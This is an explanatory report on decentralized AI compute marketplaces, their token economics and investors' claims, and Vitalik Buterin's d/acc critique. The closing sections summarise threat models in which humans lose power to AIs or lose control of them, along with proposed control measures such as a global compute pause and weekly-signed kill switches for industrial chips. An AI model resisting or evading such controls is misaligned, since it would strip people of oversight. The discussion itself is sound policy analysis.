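# Crypto investors and d/acc advocates on decentralized AI compute

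## How decentralized compute networks work

In a decentralized compute network, many independent owners supply computing hardware. They range from professional data centres to people with a gaming card at home. A blockchain, a shared ledger kept in sync across many computers, usually handles coordination and payment. The crypto industry counts these systems among its decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePIN), which pay people in tokens (tradable units on a blockchain) to supply physical equipment or services. Some crypto investors argue that such networks can reduce the control a few large companies have over AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expresses the same worry about concentrated power in a philosophy called d/acc, but doubts that decentralizing AI is enough to make it safe.

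### Chips, training and inference

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video games that carry out many simple calculations at once. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. The computer passes examples through the model, compares the output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts it. Inference means using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and doesn't change the weights.

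Inference requests are independent of one another, so machines far apart can each handle some of them, but in a large training run every chip works on the same set of weights. Decentralised.co's *Decentralised Compute*, a newsletter article sympathetic to crypto, describes the usual ways to divide the training work. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and then averages its results with all the others. When a model is too large for one chip's memory, engineers split the model itself. They may give successive layers to different machines, or divide each layer among several chips, which then exchange intermediate results at every step over links of up to 400 gigabits per second. Because the chips must wait for the slowest one, a single chip that lags by 10% slows the whole run by 10%. Developers therefore put thousands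 of GPUs in one building and connect them with special cables.

Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), estimated how long training would take without those cables. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending and receiving one full update of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at 32 bits per parameter. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training it the ordinary way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

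### Concentration in cloud and chips

Few companies can afford such buildings, and most others rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), using data from Synergy Research Group. Their share has risen slowly for years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025. The market itself has grown quickly, reaching $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

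Cloud spending is only a rough guide to who controls AI hardware, because it covers much more than AI. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated the stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia GPU. That count covers chips from only three designers, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the last two are also hyperscalers. Design and ownership are concentrated, but the machines are spread across many sites. The largest data centres each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the total.

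### Three meanings of "decentralized AI"

People use the phrase "decentralized AI" for arrangements that spread quite different things.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who controls the model | Is a token needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute marketplace | Independent suppliers | The customer, or whoever licenses the model to the customer | No, though the main networks use one |
| Training over the internet | Contributors at many sites | The organizer of the run; anyone, once the weights are public | No |
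| Local inference | The user | The user, who can choose among published models | No |

Compute marketplaces such as Akash, io.net, Render and Aethir rent out separate machines or clusters. They spread the ownership of hardware but not the control of AI models, since a company can rent GPUs from many owners to run a model it keeps private. A marketplace can also trade without its own token, as Akash has shown. Akash used to let customers pay in stablecoins, tokens whose price tracks the dollar. According to Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, this raised revenue considerably but weakened demand for AKT, the network's own token. Akash then redesigned its payments so that every transaction involves AKT again. The redesign served AKT's holders, and customers could already pay at stable prices.

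Training over the internet means training one model on machines in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections. Developers cope with slow connections mainly by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before synchronizing with the others, which cuts traffic 500-fold for a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight hurts quality as much as cutting the computing budget by a third, and estimates, by naive extrapolation, that 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of a centralized run. Developers also compress the updates. When the company Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1, it used 8 bits per number instead of 32. Contributors' machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent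 seven minutes synchronizing.

Another company, Pluralis Research, splits the model so that each contributor holds only some of its layers, which lets consumer GPUs with little memory join. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, is even easier to spread across distant machines. Much of the work is generating the attempts, and scattered machines can do that with a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date.

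Decentralized compute networks don't have to pay contributors in tokens. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Tokens may attract people who wouldn't volunteer, but they have no bearing on the training method.

Local inference means running a trained model on hardware that the user controls, such as a laptop or a home server. The user's questions need not leave the machine, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The developer still decided what went into the weights, and the user can run only published models that fit on the machine. Crypto companies sometimes use the term more loosely. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, applies it to Akash's Homenode programme, in which owners of consumer GPUs rent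 them out from home. Homenode belongs with the marketplaces because its customers use someone else's computer.

### One rental from listing to payment

On Akash, a supplier starts by registering on the blockchain. The listing gives the supplier's capacity, prices and attributes such as location and GPU model, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. The supplier then runs software that watches for orders and automatically bids on suitable ones.

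On Akash Network, a customer writes a file that specifies the program to run, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price. The customer also places at least about 5 ACT in escrow, a blockchain account that holds the money until it is due. Each ACT is a credit worth one dollar that customers can spend only on computing. This opens an order, and suppliers can bid on it for about five minutes, though most bids arrive within two. Each bidder puts down a deposit and gets it back when the bid closes. Akash says it requires this deposit for performance and security.

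The example order in Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* receives three bids of $5.40, $5.10 and $5.52 an hour. The customer does not have to choose the cheapest, and Akash lists suspiciously low prices as a warning sign. If the customer accepts the $5.10 bid, the blockchain records a lease that fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The customer then sends the full instructions directly to the supplier, who downloads the program and usually starts it within a minute. The blockchain stores the order, the bids and the lease, but the program runs on an ordinary server.

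The escrow account pays the supplier $0.0085 each time the blockchain adds a block, about every six seconds. At that rate, the minimum deposit lasts 59 minutes. If the account runs out of money, the program stops immediately, and Akash sends no automatic warning. A customer who closes the lease early gets the remaining money back.

For now, all of this happens on Akash's own blockchain. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that 97.3% of votes in a ballot that closed on 2 November 2026 backed moving the AKT token to Solana, a larger blockchain. Moving the marketplace requires a second vote, which has not been scheduled.

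### Checking the machine and the work

A customer who rents hardware from a stranger needs to check whether it is what the supplier advertised and actually serves the network, and whether it ran the program correctly. A governance text for Akash on the site Polkachu distinguishes these two checks.

Greg Osuri, Akash's founder, acknowledges in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that for most of the network's history, customers had little assurance of privacy beyond reputation, security audits and the assumption that suppliers lacked the time or incentive to look inside a customer's program. Customers can still restrict an order to audited suppliers, look up a supplier's uptime record, or compare the speed they get with the advertised specification.

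Akash now also offers remote attestation, which lets customers check a machine by relying on the chip maker instead of the supplier. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the owner cannot read it. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report containing that number, which proves that the report is fresh. The signing key traces back to AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Akash provides a separate report for each GPU. According to Red Hat (2026), a valid report from Nvidia's version confirms that the GPU is authentic and that its firmware and configuration match a known secure state.

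The feature is experimental, and only suppliers with suitable hardware can offer it. Customers who ask for a protected environment can't confirm they have one until they request the report and verify it, a step that Osuri's demonstration leaves out. A more fundamental weakness is that an unknown supplier has physical access to the machine and can tamper with it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, someone built hardware in 2025 that exploits this.

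Even sound attestation mostly settles the first check. It shows which environment started on which chip, but the customer still has to judge the quality of the output. The escrow account pays for time, regardless of results. A dissatisfied customer can close the lease and switch suppliers, losing only the hours already paid for.

### Token emissions and burn-and-mint

A new marketplace needs hardware before it can attract customers, and many networks attract hardware suppliers with token emissions, which are new tokens that the network creates and pays to suppliers whether or not customers have paid. Knower and Smac, in *DePIN's Imperfect Present & Promising Future*, written for the investment firm Compound, observe that emissions attract suppliers much better than customers. Someone with an idle GPU loses little by listing it, but customers come only if the product is worth the money.

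Many networks use a burn-and-mint design, in which the network destroys tokens when customers pay and issues new ones to suppliers. Render Network, which began with graphics rendering and now takes AI jobs, sets its prices in ordinary currency and issues tokens on a predictable schedule. Since the number of tokens burned depends on customer demand, the network can issue more or fewer tokens than it burns.

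Suppose, using invented figures, that a network issues more tokens than it burns. A customer pays $100 for computing, and the network burns $100 worth of tokens and issues $300 worth of new ones to the suppliers. Everyone who holds the token covers the $200 difference through dilution. If there were a million tokens at $1 each before, there are now 1,000,200. If investors value the network as a whole the same as before, each token is worth about 0.02% less, and holders lose about $200 in total. Holders are not charged directly, and a rising token price can hide the loss entirely.

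Customer revenue, the money that users pay for computing, covers a third of the $300 that suppliers earn in this network. The network may still look healthy from outside, because suppliers who earn well connect more machines and the GPU count rises. The arrangement can make sense as a start-up subsidy if customer payments later grow to $300 while emissions stay constant. If payments do not grow, the suppliers' income depends on people continuing to buy a token whose supply keeps expanding. Readers of any network's figures therefore need to see customer revenue separately from supplier rewards, along with utilization, the share of available hardware that customers are renting at a given time. Render Network Foundation's *Render Network stats*, the network's official dashboard, lists burned tokens and operator rewards separately.

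Akash adopted a stricter form of burn-and-mint on 23 March 2026. A customer's dollars buy AKT, which the network takes out of circulation and replaces with ACT credits of the same dollar value. When the supplier cashes in the credits, it receives AKT worth what the customer paid, so a supplier without customers receives no tokens under this mechanism. The supply of AKT changes only if its price moves in between. In Akash Network's example, a customer pays $1,000 when AKT trades at $1.14, which removes about 877 tokens. If the price has risen to $1.50 when the supplier cashes in, the supplier gets about 667 tokens and the supply shrinks by 210. If the price has fallen to $0.90, the supplier gets 1,111 and the supply grows by 234, which dilutes existing holders. To limit dilution, the network stops creating credits when the AKT it has set aside is worth less than 90% of the credits outstanding.

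## The investors' case for decentralized compute

People who hold a network's token accept dilution because they expect customer demand to outgrow it. Two American venture firms have argued at length that demand will do so. Multicoin Capital published a thesis on such networks in 2022 and later backed io.net. Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, a16z crypto, led a $43 million funding round in 2023 for Gensyn, which is building a network for training AI models. Both firms make money if the networks they describe succeed.

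Crypto investors argue that AI chips are scarce while other chips sit idle, that tokens can finance infrastructure faster than ordinary capital, and that open competition lowers prices. They also argue that because nobody owns the network, nobody can cut a developer off. They conclude that decentralized compute will spread power over AI.

### Scarce chips and idle chips

Multicoin led io.net's first funding round and joined the next. By March 2024, io.net had raised $30 million from Multicoin and others. Sengupta (2024) explained the investment that month in *Building The Internet of GPUs*, arguing that demand for AI computing exceeded even conservative estimates of chip supply. Factories could not make advanced chips such as the H100 quickly enough, and new data centres needed large sums upfront while interest rates were high. Yet cryptocurrency mining farms, half-empty data centres and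 gamers all had spare GPU capacity. io.net's software joins these GPUs into clusters for rent.

The GPU shortage was real, but its severity has varied. In early 2024, buyers waited more than six months for H100s, and some cloud companies asked start-ups for equity or a business justification before renting to them, according to Carpinito's *Decentralized Compute Networks* (2025), a Blockworks Research report. io.net paid for the report and may have had input, although Blockworks says it kept editorial control. Supply had eased somewhat by the time Carpinito wrote, but it has since tightened again. *Investing in Gimlet*, a September 2026 Andreessen Horowitz announcement by Raghuram, Wang and colleagues, reports that customers are leasing GPU capacity at record prices.

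Most of the idle chips, however, are not the kind in short supply. Sengupta acknowledges that AI work does not move automatically from uniform data-centre hardware to a mix of machines with different memory and bandwidth. The announcement's example is BC8.ai, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on io.net. One of its pictures was produced on a cluster of six gaming cards. That shows idle hardware can do useful AI work, but an image generator that runs on gaming cards does not need H100s. Carpinito similarly says that mixed hardware suits rendering and large batches of non-urgent inference, while the most reliable way to train a leading model is still to reserve space on an established supercluster.

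Pooling can also add only a limited amount of compute. Raghuram and colleagues list shortages of powered land, turbines, transformers, advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory. A network that pays chip owners in tokens can make fuller use of existing chips, but it does not increase the supply of wafers.

### Financing hardware with tokens

Multicoin's original thesis, which the firm also published in Chinese, was about physical infrastructure in general. Jain and Sengupta (2022), in *物理工作证明* ("proof of physical work"), argued that open networks could pay people for verifiable work that builds infrastructure. They expected such networks to meet local needs better than traditional companies, cost less, and often build 10 to 100 times faster.

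Their evidence for the speed was Helium, Multicoin's first investment of this kind. Helium pays people in tokens to run small wireless base stations called hotspots. It launched in August 2019 and had more than 600,000 hotspots two and a half years later, while the whole American telecoms industry had 417,000 cell towers. Jain and Sengupta concede that a hotspot does much less than a tower, but argue that a network can make up for this with many cheap hotspots. But they compare very different devices and do not say how long the towers took to build, so the range of 10 to 100 does not follow from their numbers.

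Helium grew quickly because hosts bought the hotspots, so the company didn't have to. Fortune (2025) describes a newer example, SkySafe, which sells a $949 rooftop sensor for tracking drones and pays the owner a share of revenue in a new cryptocurrency. The owner bears the risk that these payments never cover the sensor's price. *What We're Looking For in DePIN (Pt. 1)*, from Variant, another crypto investor, adds that owning part of a network can lead suppliers to recruit others.

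Growth in hardware did not guarantee a market, though. Helium built its first network for low-power devices such as environmental sensors, a market that Knower and Smac report was limited in size and value. Helium then expanded into mobile phone service. By their count, it had more than a million hotspots and about 108,000 phone subscribers.

Multicoin restated the thesis in September 2023 and extended it to computing, storage and bandwidth. Sengupta and Jain (2023), in *Exploring The Design Space Of DePIN Networks*, repeated the claim of 10 to 100 times and introduced "threshold scale", the amount of hardware a network needs before it is useful to a paying customer. A mobile network has to cover a neighbourhood before anyone there will subscribe, but a compute network can serve its first customer with one or a few machines, and their location hardly matters. Sengupta and Jain advise networks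 with a low threshold to be more sparing with tokens.

By their own reasoning, then, token finance matters less for computing than for wireless coverage, because many of the GPUs already exist and a compute marketplace can open with only a few. Tokens could matter more if they paid for new chips. Carpinito describes one way to do that, a token called the GPU income note that gives its holder a claim on future rent from a pool of GPUs. Its return depends on how much the GPUs are used, and they can break or become obsolete. The note is economically similar to an ordinary loan secured on equipment, so any advantage in speed would have to come from reaching lenders that banks and bond markets do not reach.

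### Why the networks could be cheaper

Sengupta expects lower prices for two reasons. Cloud companies charge for staff, maintenance and buildings, whereas io.net leaves most of that cost with the suppliers and coordinates them through software. Suppliers with idle machines will also accept less than a hyperscaler would, because they would otherwise earn nothing.

According to Carpinito's 2025 figures, an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, cost about $0.75 an hour on decentralized marketplaces and $2.50 to $3.00 at Amazon. An H100 cost about $2 on the marketplaces and $12 at Amazon. A start-up that ran four A100s around the clock would have cut its monthly bill from about $8,600 to $2,100 by switching from Amazon to a marketplace.

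These hourly prices are a fair comparison for work that fits on one machine. When a job spans several machines, Carpinito says, the slower connections common on decentralized networks can make training take two to three times as long. An A100 job would then effectively cost $1.50 to $2.25 for each hour of work at Amazon's speed, which reduces the saving from at least 70% to between 10% and 50%. An H100 job would still cost no more than half of Amazon's price. Customers who can tolerate interruptions could also rent Amazon's spare A100s for about $1 an hour, which would be cheaper than using the slower network.

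Carpinito expects the large cloud providers to respond to competition by cutting prices. Customers would benefit either way, but the decentralized networks would lose some of their appeal.

### From cheap computing to power over AI

Multicoin argues mainly from costs and returns, while a16z crypto says more about politics. In June 2025, a16z crypto's *Special edition* presented eleven uses for crypto in AI, framed around the question of whether large companies or communities of users will control the technology. Guy Wuollet's entry on computing begins with the commercial premise that networks can pool unused chips from gaming PCs and data centres, which could lower costs and give new developers a fairer start. Wuollet then argues that decentralized training and inference prevent hyperscalers from removing developers from their platforms, and presents this as an answer to the concentration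 of AI models in a few companies.

In April 2026, a16z crypto returned to the subject in *Why AI is so centralized*, a podcast conversation with Gensyn's founders, Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve. They argue that most AI apps depend on a few companies' data and computing, and that the next stage of AI needs a different system of ownership, coordination and verification. The firm is an investor in Gensyn, but the episode's published notes do not mention this.

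Lower prices alone would not bring about the change these authors want. The largest AI companies can buy cheap computing too, not just their challengers. If Amazon matched the networks' prices, developers would save money, but Amazon would still decide whom to serve. A network could protect a developer whom Amazon had refused even if it charged more than Amazon. The political conclusion therefore needs separate support, showing that developers would be safe from exclusion and that those who gain access could compete with the leading companies.

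Whether anyone can exclude a developer depends on how the network sells its hardware. On Akash, a customer rejected by one supplier can accept another's bid. io.net, by contrast, owns the relationship with both customers and suppliers, which Sengupta considers an advantage. Sengupta and Jain had earlier observed that businesses would usually rather buy from a conventional company than from an open network, and they recommend that a network's core team handle its first customers itself and let other companies resell the hardware later. A company in that position can turn customers away much as a hyperscaler can. Developers would get the protection Wuollet describes only once several independent sellers offered access to the same machines.

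The case also depends on access to compute being enough for smaller companies to compete. The Blockworks opinion piece *A small group of tech giants are holding AI's future hostage* warns that smaller innovators could be locked out permanently and offers decentralized computing as the alternative. That alternative is plausible for companies that adapt or run published models, since much of their work fits on a few GPUs. It is less plausible for companies that want to train models as strong as the leaders', given Carpinito's view that such training still belongs on superclusters. The networks still depend on a few chip makers, because their suppliers buy from the same firms as everyone else.

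### What the firms have done since

Multicoin Capital has widened its argument from hardware to work in general. Its *Internet Labor Markets* (2026) predicts that over the next decade most newcomers to crypto will earn tokens for work instead of buying them. The firm expects these newcomers to save their earnings and then invest them.

Multicoin Capital has also invested in related infrastructure. In 2025 it co-led a $28 million round in DoubleZero, a data network for blockchains. It then joined two other firms in leading a $1.65 billion investment in a company that would hold the token of Solana, the blockchain Akash's token holders have voted to move to. Multicoin had bought Solana tokens early at $0.04 each, according to Fortune's *Multicoin Capital*. Knower and Smac describe Solana as the usual blockchain for DePIN projects, so Multicoin can gain from the growth of these projects even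 when it owns no share of them. Outsiders cannot fully measure this financial interest because Multicoin's hedge fund does not disclose its positions in publicly traded tokens.

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in a conventional start-up, the AI inference company Gimlet, as well as in open networks, as a bet on the same shortage of computing.

### Forecasts of the market

Promoters of these networks often cite forecasts of the market's size. The largest are attributed to Messari, a crypto research firm whose analyst Sami Kassab coined the term DePIN. A widely quoted figure of $3.5 trillion by 2028 appears to come from Kassab's report, which DePIN Hub's *2024* dates to January 2023 and Motocap's *Decentralizing Hardware* calls *The DePIN Sector Map*. Kim's *DePIN Market Size Expected to Grow Up to 1000 Times* reports that Messari's Dylan Bane later worked on a second forecast with Salvador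 Gala, co-founder of the crypto investment firm Escape Velocity.

Two smaller forecasts concern computing. BlockEden.xyz's *Decentralized Compute for AI* quotes a forecast of $39.5 billion by 2033 without naming a source, and the forecast's original publication is unknown. The other comes from The Business Research Company's *Decentralized Compute Market Global Report 2026*, whose figures are listed by the reseller GII Research.

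| Forecaster | Published | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messari | Probably January 2023 | $3.5 trillion by 2028 | Spending in existing industries where DePIN could compete |
| Messari and Escape Velocity | Early 2025 | Growth of 100 to 1,000 times in ten years | Apparently the market value of tokens |
| Unknown, quoted by BlockEden.xyz | Unknown | $12.2 billion in 2024 to $39.5 billion in 2033 | "Decentralized AI compute", undefined |
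| The Business Research Company | 2026 | $7.12 billion in 2025 to $22.48 billion in 2030 | Hardware, software and services, including equipment on customers' premises |

Messari's $3.5 trillion is a total addressable market, the sum of what customers spend in industries such as telecoms, storage and computing, whether or not DePIN wins any of that business. The second forecast seems to start from the combined market value of DePIN tokens, about $50 billion at the time, which would put the result between $5 trillion and $50 trillion. Token values can rise steeply without a matching rise in customer revenue. DePIN Hub calculated that a selection of DePIN tokens gained 754% on average in the year after Kassab's report, and that Akash's token gained 2,421%. That year began near a low point for crypto prices.

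BlockEden.xyz describes the $12.2 billion for 2024 as real money flowing into alternatives to the large clouds. That is hard to reconcile with Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will reach USD130 billion by 2030* (2025), which puts worldwide revenue from all GPU rental in 2024 at $21 billion. Decentralized networks would have needed 58% of that market. The $12.2 billion forecast is either wrong or includes much more than customer revenue on these networks.

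Even at face value, the prediction of $39.5 billion does not imply that the networks will overtake the hyperscalers. It implies growth of about 14% a year, while Analysys Mason expected GPU rental as a whole to grow by about 36% a year until 2030. The same firm's newer forecast, *GPU as a service (GPUaaS)* (Attwood, 2026), puts spending at about $844 billion by 2032 if OpenAI and Anthropic buy roughly as much computing as they have announced. The predicted $39.5 billion would be less than 5% of that.

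The Business Research Company uses a broad definition and attributes part of the growth to edge computing, which places machines close to their users and doesn't require a blockchain. Even so, its total for 2025 is well below BlockEden.xyz's for 2024. io.net has paid for a second study of the sector, The Block's *The DePIN Report 2025* (2025), which discloses the commission at the top.

### Suppliers before customers

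A prominent objection to the investors' case comes from other investors. Knower and Smac, writing for Compound, warn that because tokens attract suppliers more easily than customers, demand may never appear, or may come from users who are chasing rewards and will leave when the rewards stop. Compound has its own investment thesis on these networks and recommends Multicoin's 2022 essay as further reading.

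Knower and Smac also point out that having two groups of participants doesn't by itself start the growth cycle promoters often expect, in which more suppliers attract more customers, who then attract more suppliers. They still think the model can work where it brings underused equipment closer to full capacity, which is the opportunity Sengupta sees in GPUs.

In Multicoin's reply, Sengupta and Jain argue that a network should reach threshold scale before selling in earnest, because money spent on customer services earlier is wasted. They suggest tying token rewards to use and paying tokens to resellers who meet sales targets, so that emissions reward demand as well as supply. They also cite Hivemapper, a network of drivers with dashcams, which had mapped 10% of the United States with less than 2% of its total token emissions. This is evidence of cheap supply, but gives little indication of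 whether anyone bought the maps.

The timing argument is also weaker for computing than for maps or mobile coverage. A half-built phone network is of little use, so its owners can reasonably wait for customers, but a compute marketplace can sell time on its first machine. Larger customers need larger clusters, but a marketplace with thousands of idle GPUs has long passed the threshold that Sengupta and Jain describe.

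In the io.net announcement, Sengupta concedes that most earlier compute networks had attracted little or no meaningful demand, and attributes this to the difficulty of making scattered, mismatched hardware work together. Sengupta expects io.net to succeed because it uses established tools, such as Ray and Kubernetes, to spread jobs across many machines and recover when one fails. Better software should bring in customers if poor usability kept them away, but it would solve only part of the problem if they stayed away because they wanted guaranteed service, regulatory compliance or a supplier they trusted. Carpinito lists all three among the obstacles to business adoption.

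The figures in the announcement don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that supply was far ahead of demand when Multicoin invested. io.net had gathered tens of thousands of GPUs and delivered just over 57,000 hours of computing to AI companies. If those were GPU-hours, even a network of 10,000 GPUs would have sold an average of less than six hours per GPU.

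## Buterin's d/acc and its doubts about decentralized AI

Vitalik Buterin thinks spreading powerful AI among many owners could end badly unless people get better at defending themselves against its misuse. This doubt does not depend on whether io.net and its rivals find customers.

### Two dangers

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm whose crypto arm backs Gensyn. Andreessen had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, because some technologies reduce the harm that others do, and companies that only maximize profit will not automatically build them.

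Three drawings at the start of the essay show a person on a road. Opponents of technology see safety behind and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin's version has danger behind and several roads ahead, some good and some bad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about the essay, he said the drawings adapt an internet meme about a fork in the road.

Buterin argues that AI calls for more caution than other technologies. He warns that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could kill humanity or permanently take away its power to decide its own future. He also warns that a small group could control the technology. His essay came out days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the company's chief executive, and Fortune (2023) quoted its remarks on the power centralized in that board.

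One popular answer to the second danger is to have many companies and people develop many AIs, so that none becomes much stronger than the rest. Buterin called this "polytheistic AI" and worried that the balance would not last. Ethereum's developers had tried to stop any one program or group from dominating their network, and he knew from experience how difficult that was.

His alternative is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing more power to a central authority. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. People carry air testers that detect the new virus, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. The outbreak fades within two months,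 although only about 60% of people follow basic advice on masks and staying home.

d/acc pairs defence with decentralization because each makes the other easier. People who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. Buterin expects that if attack is easier than defence, there will be general conflict until the strongest party takes charge. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, remarked that Buterin's essay combines ideas that people often think are in tension.

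### Why spreading AI is not enough

In a January 2024 essay, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, Buterin described the idea that decentralized crypto balances out centralized AI as a superficial synergy. He saw more promise in a decentralized AI with a built-in kill switch. Compute marketplaces have no such switch. Investors value the freedom to change suppliers as protection for developers, but that freedom also means that no supplier can stop a dangerous program that others are willing to run.

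A year later, Buterin was more critical. In the 2025 essay he explained d/acc by describing what happens when people drop one of its parts.

| Part left out | Resulting approach | Buterin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Decentralized e/acc, and much enthusiasm for "decentralized AI" | A constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes permanent control |
| Decentralization | Central control for the sake of safety | The centre may itself cause the harm |
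| Acceleration | Slower technological progress or a shrinking economy | The world loses large benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead |

Buterin wrote that many moderate enthusiasts for decentralized AI pay "insufficient attention" to defence. He granted that their approach may prevent the particular group they fear from establishing a global dictatorship, but argued that it leaves three other risks.

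One doubt is that giving powerful AI to more groups raises the risk of catastrophe unless defences improve too. As an invented example, suppose 100 independent groups each have an AI that could help create a plague, and each has a 1% chance a year of misusing it or losing control of it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 63%.

Catastrophe, or the fear of it, could then bring back the concentration of power that decentralization was meant to prevent. Frightened people may accept the rule of anyone who offers protection, and that ruler may never step down. Finally, humans as a whole could lose power to AIs. Spreading ownership of AIs among more people does not prevent this if the AIs end up making the important decisions.

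The first two risks depend on attack being easier than defence, which varies by field. Buterin is fairly hopeful about computer security, where mathematical proofs that programs are correct and better ways to isolate programs are helping defenders. Wider access to AI could also help these defenders by letting small organizations check their own software. Pathogens are harder to defend against, which is why so much of d/acc concerns air filters, virus tests and vaccines.

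Compute marketplaces supply general-purpose hardware, so they don't favour defence over attack. The same rented GPU can search for a vaccine or for a weakness in a hospital's computers. By Buterin's standard, a marketplace contributes to d/acc only if its customers use it mainly for defence, and the investors' case includes no way to ensure that.

Buterin gives crypto a large role in d/acc. He expects crypto communities to test new defensive tools early, and wants blockchain developers to share their work on secure hardware and software. He is also designing ways to fund projects that benefit many people but have no obvious way to charge them. In one, called deep funding, human jurors answer a small random sample of questions about which projects contributed most to a result. Competing AI models answer the rest, and the system gives most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'.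 Buterin is looking for ways to pay for work that the market neglects, whereas Multicoin wants tokens to finance infrastructure that will eventually earn money from customers.

### Warmer views of decentralized AI

Some people who use the d/acc label are more enthusiastic about decentralized AI. Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a day of d/acc talks in November 2024. The conference's description of the last session, *d/acc closing panel* by Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), lists decentralized AI among the day's themes, along with biological defence and crypto security. Buterin's account two months later names biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology, but omits decentralized AI. He also mentions people who call themselves d/acc but openly describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

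Supporters of decentralized AI can answer Buterin's doubts with his own examples. He blames central institutions for some of the worst failures of the Covid pandemic, including the World Health Organization's years-long delay in acknowledging that the virus is airborne, and warns that governments and large companies could make similar mistakes with AI. If they do, independent computing is a defence, because it lets outsiders build alternatives and check official claims. This is a good argument for keeping some AI outside central control. It is weaker support for the claim that outsiders could contain an AI disaster, a problem Buterin thinks most enthusiasts neglect.

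Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology should progress as fast as possible. He and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. The hosts contrast e/acc with a more careful acceleration, which Buterin favours to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The debate covered open-source software, open hardware, AI that people run locally, and whether anyone should slow AI down.

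MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand summary, reports that both speakers worried about monopoly. Buterin wanted defensive, decentralized infrastructure to guard against it, while Verdon argued that broad acceleration is the best remedy. Verdon's answer depends on rivals being able to keep catching up with the leader, and it fails if the leader can use its AI to pull further ahead. Even a successful balance between rivals would leave the risks of catastrophe and of humans losing power to AIs.

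Like Buterin, the investors object to a few companies deciding who may use AI. But their remedy is closer to Verdon's, because they want more computing for more people without asking what it will be used for.

### The compute pause

In his 2025 essay, Buterin also responds to critics in AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there was no time to build all the defences d/acc requires, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay.

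Buterin prefers to regulate AI through legal liability for the damage it causes. He would place liability mainly on users, because they decide what to do with a model, and also on the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophe liable, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines. This could seriously harm decentralized networks. A professional data centre can hire security staff and buy insurance, but someone renting out a gaming card from home may decide that a few dollars a day is not worth the risk of a ruinous lawsuit.

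If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a compute pause. Governments would prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years, and do so if AI showed signs of causing a catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Simpler ways to prepare include registering AI hardware and verifying its location.

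A more advanced version would build a component into every new industrial AI chip. The chip would run only if it received digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not approve one owner's machines without approving everyone's. Buterin likes this because governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster. But any one body could stop all the chips by withholding its signature, which would make a pause easy to start and give each body a great deal of power.

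Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin does not want kill switches in people's laptops, and he expects the nuisance of a weekly online check to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. He accepts that the pause would be temporary, because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

The pause would also stop industrial chips on decentralized networks. An H100 rented through Akash would stop in the same week as one at Amazon, whoever owned it. This conflicts with the hope that nobody can interrupt a decentralized network. The pause is still compatible with a narrower version of the investors' goal, because the signatures could not be used to exclude one particular developer.

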